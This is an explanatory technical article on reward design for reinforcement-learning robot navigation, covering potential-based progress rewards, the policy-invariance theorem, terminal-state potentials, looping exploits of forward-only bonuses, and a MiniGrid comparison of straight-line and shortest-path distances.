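# Reward design for safe navigation policies: progress rewards built from potentials, and constraints in place of reward tuning

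## What is a navigation policy rewarded for?

In reinforcement learning, a machine improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a single number, the reward, as feedback. In robot navigation, the machine is a wheeled or legged robot that has to reach a given spot without hitting anything, usually without a map. It makes thousands of attempts, mostly in simulation because crashes damage hardware, and the training software computes a reward after every small movement. The designer writes the formula for the reward rather than programming the route or the evasive manoeuvres, so the robot's behaviour follows from that formula, including behaviour the designer never wanted.

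### Robot, policy and return

Most of these robots carry a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. In *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017) trained a Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot, on fourteen input numbers: only ten laser distances, the distance and angle to the goal, and the robot's previous speed and turning rate. The policy outputs a forward speed of up to 0.5 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 1 radian per second. The robot could not reverse, because the laser did not cover the area behind it.

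The layout has barely changed since. The policy in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes in laser distances, the distance and angle to the goal, and the current speeds. It outputs a speed between 0 and 0.5 metres per second and a turning rate of at most a quarter-turn per second. Some robots are more capable, such as the one in *Beyond Specialization* (2026), which has 1,200 laser rays and a top speed of 3 metres per second.

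The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the robot's situation at one moment. (Strictly, the laser captures only part of the situation, since it can't see behind walls, but robotics papers often call the sensor readings the state anyway.) The *action* is the pair of commands the robot carries out next. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, here a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt, which runs from a starting position until the robot arrives, crashes or runs out of time. Wang and colleagues allow 200 steps per episode.

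Training aims at the policy with the highest average *return*. The return is the sum of all the rewards in an episode, with later rewards weighted down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number just below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. *EIDA* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of transferring policies from simulation to real robots, uses a γ of 0.99, with ten commands sent to the robot each second. A reward 100 steps away, or ten seconds of driving, therefore counts for 37% of its full value, and a reward 200 steps away counts for 13%.

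A learning algorithm uses the rewards to update the policy network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm still in common use, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates, from the discounted rewards that followed, whether each action did better or worse than expected in that state. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, while a clipping rule removes the gain from changing an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. Some of the robots in this section instead use soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores old steps and learns from them repeatedly, but SAC also learns the task from the reward.

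### Three terms

One reward formula turns up again and again in this literature. At each step the robot gets one of these amounts:

- a success reward, if it has come within a set distance of the goal;
- a collision charge, if it has hit something;
- otherwise a progress reward, c × (old distance to the goal − new distance), which turns negative when the robot moves away.

Tai and colleagues used this formula in 2017 and said they picked the constants "trivially". Wang and colleagues give a reward of +10 for success and −10 for collision. Qian and colleagues also give +10 for success, scale progress by c = 2 and include no time penalty. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same formula. Some of this agreement comes from one group's habit, since the Wang and Qian papers share several authors.

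The progress reward is small at each step but can add up to more than the success reward. Suppose a robot starts 5 metres from its goal and drives straight at it at 0.5 metres per second, with ten commands a second. Success earns +10, and c = 2. Each step brings the robot 5 centimetres closer and earns 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the progress rewards from the first 99 steps are worth 6.3 at the start and the success reward at the hundredth step is worth 3.7, so more than half of the discounted return comes from getting closer to the goal.

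A crash usually ends the episode, so the robot also loses any reward it would have collected afterwards. The robot in the example has a return of 10 ahead of it, so crashing now, with a reward of −10, leaves it 20 worse off. An untrained robot that was never going to arrive has much less to lose. The sign of the other rewards matters for the same reason. If every step has a negative reward and a crash ends the episode, crashing early can give a higher return than continuing. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which trains another robot with LiDAR, uses a goal reward of 10 on arrival and 0 otherwise. It prefers that range to one from −1 to 0 to discourage the policy from learning to crash immediately.

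Training episodes conventionally end at the first collision. Wang and colleagues instead let the simulated robot continue until its second, while still penalizing collisions. Average success on an unseen layout rose from 74% to 80%, even though any collision during testing still counted as failure. But with a limit of 50 collisions per episode, success stayed below that of the conventional rule throughout training, probably because near-identical crashes filled the robot's stored experience.

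### Why success alone teaches slowly

A designer could drop the progress reward and reward the policy only for arrival. A reward like this, which is zero except at rare events, is called *sparse*. It has the advantage of describing only the task, but an untrained policy almost never arrives, so it almost never receives the reward.

A rough calculation shows how rarely an untrained robot would reach its goal by chance. Suppose the robot picks a random heading on an open floor and holds it, which is a generous assumption. The goal is 5 metres away, and the robot has to come within 0.2 metres of it, the radius used in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Seen from the start, the goal spans 0.08 of the 6.28 radians around the robot, so about one heading in 79 leads there. Now suppose the route has two doorways, each 0.9 metres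 wide and 2 metres from the point where the robot picks a new heading. About one heading in 14 goes through each doorway, so the chance of completing the trip falls to roughly 1 in 16,000. Qian and colleagues train for two million steps, which would be 10,000 episodes at 200 steps each. The chance that none of those episodes reached the goal would be slightly more than half.

If the robot never reaches the goal in a batch, all returns are zero and PPO has nothing to reinforce. Adding a collision penalty only distinguishes crashing from not crashing, so a robot that stands still avoids the penalty as reliably as one that steers well. A progress reward provides useful information from the first batch. In the example above, a step towards the goal receives a reward of 0.1 and a step away receives −0.1, even if the robot never reaches the goal.

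*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that depended only on arrival and collision. The robots are tiny magnetically driven swimmers, one of them a coated pollen grain about 20 micrometres across, and their policies learn in simulated blood vessels. With this reward, PPO rarely converged within 500 iterations, which is close to 100 million steps at the batch size of 196,608. The resulting policy was usable only on the smallest open map, and its performance deteriorated markedly as the map grew.

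Sparse rewards do not always fail. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained a PPO agent in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and rewarded it only for success. The maps were 9 × 9 cells, and the agent could see only a 7 × 7 patch. By the end of training, it solved every test map where it had to find the gap in a wall, and 76% of those where the barrier was lava, which ends the episode on contact. The agent learned to avoid the lava, and deaths were common only early in training. Later failures were mostly timeouts, and in 88% of the timeouts the agent had never got through the opening in the lava.

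The same pattern appears outside robotics. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that generate video. A success-only reward was enough for mazes, where the model already succeeded fairly often, but it gave little useful signal on the puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, where the success rate started near zero. *ZeroVLN* (2026), a method for training a vision-language model to navigate, includes a progress reward for this case, since attempts that all fail still differ in how close they came. Whether a success-only reward is enough depends on how often the untrained policy succeeds by luck, and in the rough calculation two doorways made such success two hundred times rarer.

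### Three jobs for one number

Designers use the reward to do three things: state the task, which is to be at the goal; speed up learning, through the progress reward; and forbid danger, through the collision penalty and any other terms they add.

Sun and colleagues similarly divide the reward into task, shaping and regularisation terms, and their experiments suggest that these have different effects. Shaping, which rewards progress, mainly changed how fast training converged. Regularisation, which favours smooth motion and distance from walls, had only a modest effect on speed but improved smoothness by about a third and obstacle clearance by 2.1 to 2.5%. However, they split the terms that deal with danger, counting the collision penalty as part of the task and clearance as regularisation.

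All the terms, whatever they are called, are added into one reward. Xiong and colleagues train a car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends. They give it 500 for reaching the goal and subtract 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. At every step they also add its absolute speed, its absolute turning rate and the part of its speed that points towards the goal. They chose the large numbers so that safety "clearly dominates" the small ones, which is true at any single step but less certain over a few seconds. By their own formulas, full speed with the steering hard over earns up to 4.6 per step from the two movement terms alone, so about 25 steps, or two and a half seconds, offset the penalty for a collision. The size of a penalty is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the robot can earn in the meantime. Still, the reward evidently worked well enough, since their policy beat the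 classical planners in their comparison.

Other designs add more terms. *Beyond Specialization* adds a penalty when the nearest laser reading falls below a safety threshold. The robot in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* has to hold a reference speed, stay near a reference path and drive smoothly, as well as reach the goal. Each term needs a weight, and changing one weight changes how much the other terms count by comparison.

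The three jobs need different kinds of numbers. A success reward only has to make arriving better than not arriving. A learning aid should ideally not affect the finished policy, and a discounted form of the progress reward, built from a potential function, keeps the optimal policies optimal. An acceptable collision rate has to come from outside the training process, from whoever is accountable for the robot. A collision penalty of −10 sets a trade-off between collisions and progress rather than an acceptable rate. With c = 2, one collision cancels the reward for 5 metres of progress.

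The question is therefore whether to forbid unsafe behaviour through a constraint instead of the reward. A *cost* is a signal, separate from the reward, that records unsafe events, for example by counting 1 for each collision. A *cost limit* is the highest average cost a policy may incur. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit, so the designer no longer has to decide how many metres of progress offset a collision. If the limit is one collision per hundred episodes, a policy that averages two is ruled out, however quickly it reaches the goal.

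## How is a progress reward built from a potential, and what does it leave unchanged?

An extra reward can change what a robot learns to do, as well as how fast it learns. In the standard example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated rider was trained to balance a bicycle and ride to a goal. In the first experiments, the rider was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away. It circled around its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to the original account quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

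On a circle that does not enclose the goal, the rider's nearest and farthest points from the goal are opposite each other, and their distances from it differ by the circle's diameter. If the bonus is proportional to the distance gained, a lap at a radius of 20 metres earns a bonus for 40 metres of approach and no penalty for 40 metres of retreat. Each further lap earns the same bonus, whereas reaching the goal ends the bonuses.

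Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now give 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step in the wrong direction fixes this, because the round trip then gives −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

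### The formula

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state according to how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. The robot receives F on top of the task's own reward. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not have this form.

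For navigation, the obvious potential is minus the distance to the goal. Suppose that Φ is minus the distance in metres, that γ is 0.99, and that the robot moves half a metre per step. (Real robots move a few centimetres per step, but half a metre keeps the numbers round.) Then:

- a step from 10 m to 9.5 m earns 0.99 × (−9.5) + 10 = 0.595;
- standing still at 10 m earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1;
- a step back from 9.5 m to 10 m earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9.5 = −0.4.

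The second number looks like a mistake, since the robot earns a reward for standing still, and the reward is larger the farther it is from the goal. The third looks too small, because the penalty for stepping back is less than the reward for stepping forward. Both effects come from the discount factor and disappear when the rewards of a whole episode are added up.

### The telescoping sum

Consider an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the shaping rewards contribute:

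- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends remain:

γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The same cancellation works for an episode of any length n, so the discounted shaping rewards telescope to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of the final state is zero, the robot's total discounted shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the episode started, which the policy does not control.

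In the example, −Φ(s₀) is 10. A robot that drives straight to the goal earns 10 in discounted shaping. So does one that stands still forever, because its 0.1 per step adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. A robot that shuttles between 10 m and 9.5 m forever earns 0.595 − 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.199 per round trip, the same as standing still for two steps, so its total is also 10. Since shaping adds the same amount to all three, the preference among them depends on the success reward.

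Without discounting, a robot that stood still for 324 steps, the time limit in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid-world maps, would collect 32.4 in shaping, while one that drove to the goal would collect just under 11. An engineer who watches undiscounted episode totals during training may therefore see the idle robot score higher than the successful one, although the discounted objective in the theorem ranks them correctly. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that PPO learns from single steps and short stretches of reward, so the equality over a whole episode does not determine how training goes.

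### The two halves of the theorem

The first half of the 1999 theorem follows from the telescoping sum. Shaping of this form changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best afterwards. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any potential function, even a poorly chosen one, and for any multiple of it. A designer can therefore make the progress reward ten times larger without changing which policies are optimal.

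Klassen notes that because the shift is the same for every policy, the gaps between policies also stay the same. A policy that comes within 0.5 of the best return on the shaped task therefore comes within 0.5 of the best return on the original task. This matters because no one trains a neural network to exact optimality.

A second extension covers robots that act on partial observations, such as laser scans, whereas the original theorem is about policies that act on the full state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar observe that the guarantee carries over because the telescoping sum holds for every path the robot takes, however it chose its actions. The training software can compute Φ from a full map of the simulated building even though the robot never receives that map.

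The other half of the theorem runs in the opposite direction. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes something more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also safe, but it adds no guidance.)

Suppose two corridors lead from A to B, and a bonus that is not a potential difference gives the robot 0.5 more in total for taking the left one. The bonus makes the robot choose the left corridor if the right one is better by only 0.2, but doesn't change its choice if the right one is better by 2. A designer who knows the building can check which case applies, but one who writes a reward for thousands of random layouts cannot, and only the potential form is safe in all of them. With a potential, neither corridor can earn a larger total bonus,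 because equally long routes from A to B earn the same discounted shaping reward, and any difference caused by length cancels out by the end of the episode.

By the theorem, any bonus not built from a potential changes the best policy in at least one environment, though it may leave the best policy unchanged in others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a known task.

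### Shaping as a first guess

Four years later, Wiewiora (2003) explained the extra reward's effect differently in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values. Each entry estimates the return the robot can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and acts well from then on. After every step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state, then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way toward that sum.

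Wiewiora compared two such learners. One starts with a table of zeros, say, and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but each entry in its table starts at Φ(s). On the same experiences, both make the same corrections. The step from 10 m to 9.5 m shows how:

- With shaping, the reward is 0.595, and the old and new estimates are both 0. The error is 0.595.
- Without shaping, the reward is 0, the old estimate is −10 and the new one is −9.5. The error is 0.99 × (−9.5) + 10 = 0.595.

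The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state. A learner that picks actions by comparing their Q-values will behave identically with either table. This covers the usual ways of choosing: taking the action with the highest value, taking it except for occasional random moves, or picking each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its value. Wiewiora proved the result for Q-learning and reported that it extends to related methods such as Sarsa, the algorithm used for the bicycle.

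Potential-based shaping gives the learner a first guess about how good each state is. A good guess speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but enough experience overrides either. The ideal guess is each state's true value under the best policy. Klassen describes a grid world in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Ng and colleagues estimated each state's value there as the negative of its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

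Minus the distance in metres is a cruder guess at the true value. With a success reward of 10, the true value of standing 10 metres away, 20 steps from arrival, is about 8.3, but the potential there is −10. Wiewiora warned that when estimates start too low, the time a learner needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In this example, all actions at 10 metres start at −10. If the robot happens to stand still first, its estimate for standing still rises slightly, and a learner that always takes the highest-valued action will keep standing still until it makes a random move. The 0.1 reward for standing still doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can delay the learner in finding it.

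PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state, rather than keeping a table of Q-values. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the same correspondence holds for the critic: if its prediction drops by exactly Φ, the errors PPO learns from are unchanged. This requires an accurate critic, correct handling of time limits and rewards that the software does not rescale. Their set-up rescaled rewards, as is common, so the correspondence was only approximate.

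### Plain progress and forward-only bonuses

Most navigation papers use neither the bicycle's bonus nor the exact formula. They use the plain difference, old distance minus new distance, without the discount factor. The relation to the exact form takes one line. With Φ equal to minus the distance d,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = d − γd′ = (d − d′) + (1 − γ)d′

so the plain progress reward is the exact one minus (1 − γ) times the new distance. At γ = 0.99 the robot in effect pays an extra 1% of its remaining distance at every step. The table compares three rewards for the robot that starts 10 metres away. The last two rows give discounted totals for shaping alone.

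| Behaviour | Exact form | Plain progress | Forward-only bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 10 m to 9.5 m | 0.595 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stand still at 10 m | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step back from 9.5 m to 10 m | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shuttle between 10 m and 9.5 m for ever | 10 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Drive straight to the goal | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The forward-only bonus reproduces the bicycle's problem. Each round trip earns 0.5 and takes two steps, so endless shuttling is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 25. Driving to the goal is worth about 17, made up of 9.1 in bonuses and a success reward of 10 that discounting reduces to 8.3. Driving up to the last half-metre and shuttling there is worth the most, about 29. The success reward would have to exceed roughly 24 for arriving to be the best choice. A limit of 200 steps does not help much, because shuttling from the start is still worth about 22.

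Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that a bonus counting only rises in the potential is positive around any closed loop on which the potential varies, because the rises add up to as much as the falls. In their grid world, a robot needs six actions to move one cell forward and return to its starting pose, because it has to turn around twice. Repeating this loop forever earns about 2, which is of the same order as reaching the goal. The robot did not learn the task in any of their 20 training runs with this bonus.

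Plain progress avoids that trap almost completely. The shuttling robot nets only 0.005 per round trip, because the loss comes one step after the gain and discounting shrinks it slightly. If the robot shuttles forever, its total is 0.25. But plain progress changes how arriving compares with everything else. The exact form gives 10 both to the robot that arrives and to the robot that never moves, while plain progress gives them 9.1 and 0.

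Usually this extra push is in the direction the designer wants, which probably explains why so few papers include the discount factor. But it also affects how much danger is worth accepting. Suppose the robot has two routes to the goal. The direct route takes 20 steps, with some chance of a crash on the first step. The safe route keeps the robot 10 metres from the goal for 40 steps before the same 20-step approach. Success earns +10 and a crash −10.

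With the exact form, the shaping rewards cancel out, so the best route depends only on the success and collision rewards. The direct way is worth 8.3 if it succeeds and the detour is worth 5.5, so the robot should take the direct way as long as the crash risk is below 15%, whatever the weight on progress. With plain progress, the direct way is worth 17.4 if it succeeds and the detour 11.6, because the detour delays the progress rewards as well as the success reward. The break-even crash risk rises to 21%, or to 24% if the designer doubles the weight on progress.

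Exact shaping preserves the trade-off the designer set between reaching the goal and crashing, whereas with a plain progress reward, each change to the progress weight shifts that trade-off slightly.

### Why the potential must be zero where an episode ends

The telescoping sum left two terms, γⁿΦ(sₙ) and −Φ(s₀), and so far we have assumed that the first is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that if it isn't, it can favour one ending over another, because the final state depends on what the robot did.

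His counterexample has two terminal states. Reaching the first earns nothing and reaching the second earns 100, so the second is better. The designer gives the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a start with potential zero, the robot now earns 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. It therefore prefers the first whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes the values used in robotics.

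To fix this, the potential itself has to be zero in whatever state an episode ends. If the robot passes through that state in another episode without stopping, the usual potential applies there. Setting the shaping reward to zero on the last step, as Grześ himself once proposed, is not enough, because the same imbalance can occur one state earlier. Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined for actions taken in the goal. Grześ points out that this does not cover the step into the goal, which is where the goal's potential enters the formula.

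A potential equal to minus the distance to the goal is already 0 at the goal, but not where the robot crashes. Suppose the robot has driven from 10 m to 4 m from the goal and then hits a wall. The crash ends the episode, so the potential there must be 0 rather than −4, and the last step earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0 − (−4) = +4. The best ordinary step from the same place, half a metre forward, earns 0.99 × (−3.5) − (−4) = 0.535.

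So the robot receives seven times as much shaping for crashing as for a step of progress. The theorem still holds, because the total discounted shaping is the same whether the robot crashes or arrives. The twelve steps from 10 m to 4 m earned 6.45, and the +4 for the crash adds 3.55 after discounting, which brings the total to 10. The collision penalty and the missed success reward then make the crash the worse outcome, as they would without shaping. But an algorithm has to account for the whole episode to make that comparison. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derived the same effect for lava in their grid world, where halfway along the route a step into lava earns 0.5 and the best forward step earns 0.12. They predicted, and measured, more deaths early in training, when the policy is still close to random.

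Leaving the potential at −4 at the crash site removes the bonus, but in effect adds 4 to the collision penalty. The added penalty equals the distance to the goal in metres, so it would be 9 for a crash 9 metres away and only 0.5 for one half a metre away. The robot would therefore learn to treat collisions near the goal as less serious. A designer may want a larger collision penalty, but is unlikely to want one that shrinks near the goal.

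Adding a constant to the potential does not solve the problem either. With Φ = 10 − distance everywhere except at terminal states, the reward for every non-terminal step falls by 0.1, so standing still at 10 m gives zero. The crash at 4 m now gives −6 instead of +4. But arriving from half a metre away gives −9.5, which cancels nearly all of the success reward of 10 on the step where success happens. The ranking of policies is the same as before.

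The same arithmetic explains why a penalty on every step can make an early crash worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, a constant potential of 10 subtracts 0.1 from the reward on every step except the last, when it subtracts 10. A time penalty of 0.1 per step omits that final subtraction, so the total penalty grows with the length of the episode, and crashing early reduces it.

An episode can also end because time runs out, leaving the robot in an ordinary state, perhaps 10 metres from the goal. Grześ treats that state as terminal and sets its potential to zero, which gives the robot +10 on its last step even though it has not reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the normal potential there and accept an error of at most 4% of the largest potential after 324 steps. With a limit of 200 steps, the figure would be 13%. The normal potential is right if the training software estimates what the robot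 would have earned after the cut-off, because the episode is then treated as continuing. If the software assigns zero value to everything after the cut-off, the potential should be zero too.

### What published rewards use

The three-term formula in the robot papers by Tai, Wang, Qian and their colleagues uses plain progress, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Plain progress is close to the form the theorem requires when γ is near 1 and distances are short. The formula gives no progress reward on the last step, so a robot that crashes gets no +4 and keeps the progress reward it has already earned.

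A recent indoor system goes further from the exact form while using its vocabulary. Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026), in *LCLA*, train a small wheeled robot to follow instructions such as "navigate to the chair". They first train an expert policy with PPO in a simulated room, where it receives exact positions instead of camera images. Its reward includes plain progress with a weight of 15 and a success reward of 200. It also includes what they call a distance potential term,

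−10 × (1 − e^(−d/5))

where d is the current distance in metres. This is a function of one state, not a difference between two. At 5 metres it charges the robot 6.3 per step for being there. As a potential in the exact formula with γ = 0.99, the same function would give the robot about +0.08 for a step of 1.7 centimetres towards the goal, the distance it covers in one control step at half a metre per second.

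Plain progress already contains an implicit penalty of this kind, equal to (1 − γ) times the distance. With a weight of 15 and the same γ, that penalty is 0.75 per step at 5 metres, so the so-called potential term adds one about eight times as large. On its own, the added penalty would only make the robot hurry. But Subedi and colleagues also reward the robot by up to 8.6 per step for facing the goal, which more than offsets the distance penalty. A robot that stops 1.6 metres from its target, just outside the success radius of 1.5 metres, and faces it receives about 5.9 per step. At 30 steps a second, this adds up to as much as the success reward in a little over one second.

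The trained expert still reached its goal in 97.7% of trials in the training room. A reward whose formula favours loitering can still produce a policy that arrives, because training starts from one policy and improves it until it works well enough, without searching all possible policies. The theorem describes the best policies under a reward, and PPO may never get near them.

The forward-only bonus is also still in use. In *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025) trained a policy for the BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle, to cross a rectangular area with ten obstacles. They measured progress p from 0 at the entrance to 1 at the exit. The vehicle receives a reward when p rises, with extra rewards at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way. When p falls or stays the same, the progress reward is zero.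 Colliding or leaving the area ends the episode with a penalty, and reaching the exit ends it with a success reward.

This reward is essentially the same as the bicycle's, and the vehicle could exploit it in the same way, by driving in circles. It moves at constant speed and can turn by up to 45 degrees per step, so it can complete a circle in eight steps. The printed formula makes circling even more rewarding because it multiplies the coefficient b by p itself rather than by the change in p, perhaps because of an error in the write-up. Under this formula, a forward step near the exit earns nine or ten times as much as one near the entrance. If about half the steps of a circle count as progress, endless circling at p = 0.9 is worth between 8 and 10 times b, and the success reward has to be larger than that to make leaving worthwhile. Circling across the three-quarter mark could earn more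 if the vehicle collects the reward for passing that mark at every crossing.

In 100 test episodes, the vehicle reached the exit 55 times, collided 17 times and left the area 28 times, so it never circled until time ran out. One likely reason is that Mari and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.95. At this value, an endless stream of equal rewards is worth 20 times a single one, compared with 100 times at γ = 0.99, so a moderate success reward is enough to outweigh the stream. The policy's safety then depends on the size of the success reward and the choice of γ. Penalizing lost progress by as much as equal progress earns would have removed most of that dependence.

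## Does a progress reward speed up learning, and which distance should it use?

The invariance theorem applies only to finished policies, not to how long it takes to learn them. Two potentials can leave the same policy optimal even though a robot learns quickly with one and fails to learn with the other.

The potential is ideal as a first guess when it equals each state's true value under the best policy. Klassen notes that every state then has a remaining value of zero. The best action then earns a shaped reward of zero and any worse action earns less, so the learner only has to look one step ahead.

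Even this ideal potential can fail if the Q-values start at the wrong number. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave it to a learner with a table of Q-values on a 25 × 25 grid and varied only the initial Q-value, which did not change the optimal policy. The learner converged quickly when the values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. With a starting value of 1, the value of each action the learner tries drops below those of untried actions, so it has to try them all, possibly several times. With −1, the value of a bad action tried early can rise above the rest, and the learner then keeps repeating it.

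### Why a straight line leads into walls

For navigation, choosing a potential mostly means choosing a distance. Suppose a small grid has its start at column 1, row 1 and its goal at column 7, row 7, with a wall filling column 4 except for an opening in row 2. An agent that keeps reducing its straight-line distance to the goal ends up against the wall at column 3, row 7, with the goal 4 cells away. To reach the opening, it has to walk five cells back along the wall. Each step has a negative shaping reward because it increases the straight-line distance, which reaches 6.4 by the fifth step.

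The shortest-path distance is 14 steps in that corner and 9 beside the opening. With this distance, each step back along the wall has a positive reward, about 0.09 if the designer scales the potential to −1 at the start.

The straight-line potential restores the reward it subtracted earlier in the episode once the agent is through the opening. But PPO gives most weight to what happens soon after an action. With the settings that Khabibullaev and Dandekar use, an error signal 20 steps later carries 29% of the weight of an immediate one. An untrained agent also rarely gets through the opening, so it rarely recovers the subtracted reward.

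*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent with PPO in a two-dimensional maze and gave it more reward the closer it ended each episode to the goal, measured in a straight line. The agent learned to exploit a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any run. Reaching the goal still earned the highest reward, so the best policy had not changed, but the agent was stuck at a *local optimum*, where every small change in behaviour lowers the reward.

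The same problem can occur without walls. In another of their tasks, the agent moves over a 13 × 13 grid of pixels and switches them on or off to copy a picture. Its distance from the goal is the number of wrong pixels. A competent agent needs no detour because it can reduce this distance with every switch. But an untrained agent switches pixels at random, which usually adds errors, so PPO learned to stop switching and made no progress.

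The shortest-path distance removes the problem with walls, but it needs a map. On a grid, the training software can use breadth-first search, which marks the goal 0, its free neighbours 1, their unmarked free neighbours 2, and so on until it has covered every cell the agent can reach. Dijkstra's algorithm does the same when steps have different lengths. Only the training software needs the map, but a robot that trains in a real, unmapped building can't use this distance.

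Ng and colleagues ran their 1999 experiments on potential-based shaping in open grids, where the number of rows plus columns to the goal is the shortest-path distance. The experiments therefore did not show the difference between using shortest-path distance and using a distance that ignores walls.

### 160 runs on two small grids

Later studies found that distances that account for obstacles work better, but most of them used rewards outside the exact potential form, which could also explain the improvement. Khabibullaev and Dandekar isolated the effect of distance by training PPO on the MiniGrid wall and lava tasks with the exact form, changing only the reward. The agent had no memory and saw a patch of either 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

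They also pre-registered the experiment, fixing the comparisons, measurements and statistical tests before the runs began. They ran each combination of task, view and reward with 10 different random seeds, for a total of 160 runs of 3 million steps each.

They tested the policy on 20 unseen maps every 20,000 steps. Their main measure was the area under the curve of success against training time, scaled from 0 to 1. A run that fails on every map for the first half of training and succeeds on every map afterwards scores 0.5. The table gives the average over 10 runs.

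| Task and view | Sparse reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Forward-only bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential helped a great deal. By the end of training with the larger view, the agent succeeded on 93% of maps with the shortest-path potential, 76% with the sparse reward and 61% with the straight-line potential. Three of the ten straight-line runs and one of the sparse runs never learned the task. With this view, the shortest-path potential's advantage over the straight-line potential was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.014). Its advantage over the sparse reward was borderline (p = 0.0499), but it was clearer in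 the 5 × 5 runs (p = 0.007).

The straight-line potential gave no measurable benefit anywhere. On the wall task with the smaller view, it slowed learning, with an area of 0.82 against 0.94 for the sparse reward (p = 0.002). On tasks like these, a designer who can only compute a straight-line distance might do better without a progress reward.

The gain on the lava task came from the agent finding the opening. In the 7 × 7 tests, 23% of all episodes with the straight-line potential ran out of time before the agent crossed the lava, compared with 6% for the shortest-path potential. On the wall task, agents trained with the sparse reward already scored 0.89 with the larger view, so a progress reward could add very little.

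The 20 failed runs with the forward-only bonus used the same straight-line distance, and their finished policies looped in nearly every test episode. Undiscounted bonuses in episodes that timed out totaled 11.0 to 11.5, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 with the straight-line potential.

### More deaths early in training

Both potentials made the agent die more often while it was learning. During the first 500,000 steps with the 7 × 7 view, 22.5% of training episodes ended in lava with the sparse reward, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the 5 × 5 view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

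Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase, because a step into lava earns a shaping bonus. The straight-line potential probably did worse because it also draws the agent up to the lava at places where there is no opening. (The lowest death rate, 7.7%, belonged to the forward-only bonus, whose agents were busy going round in circles.)

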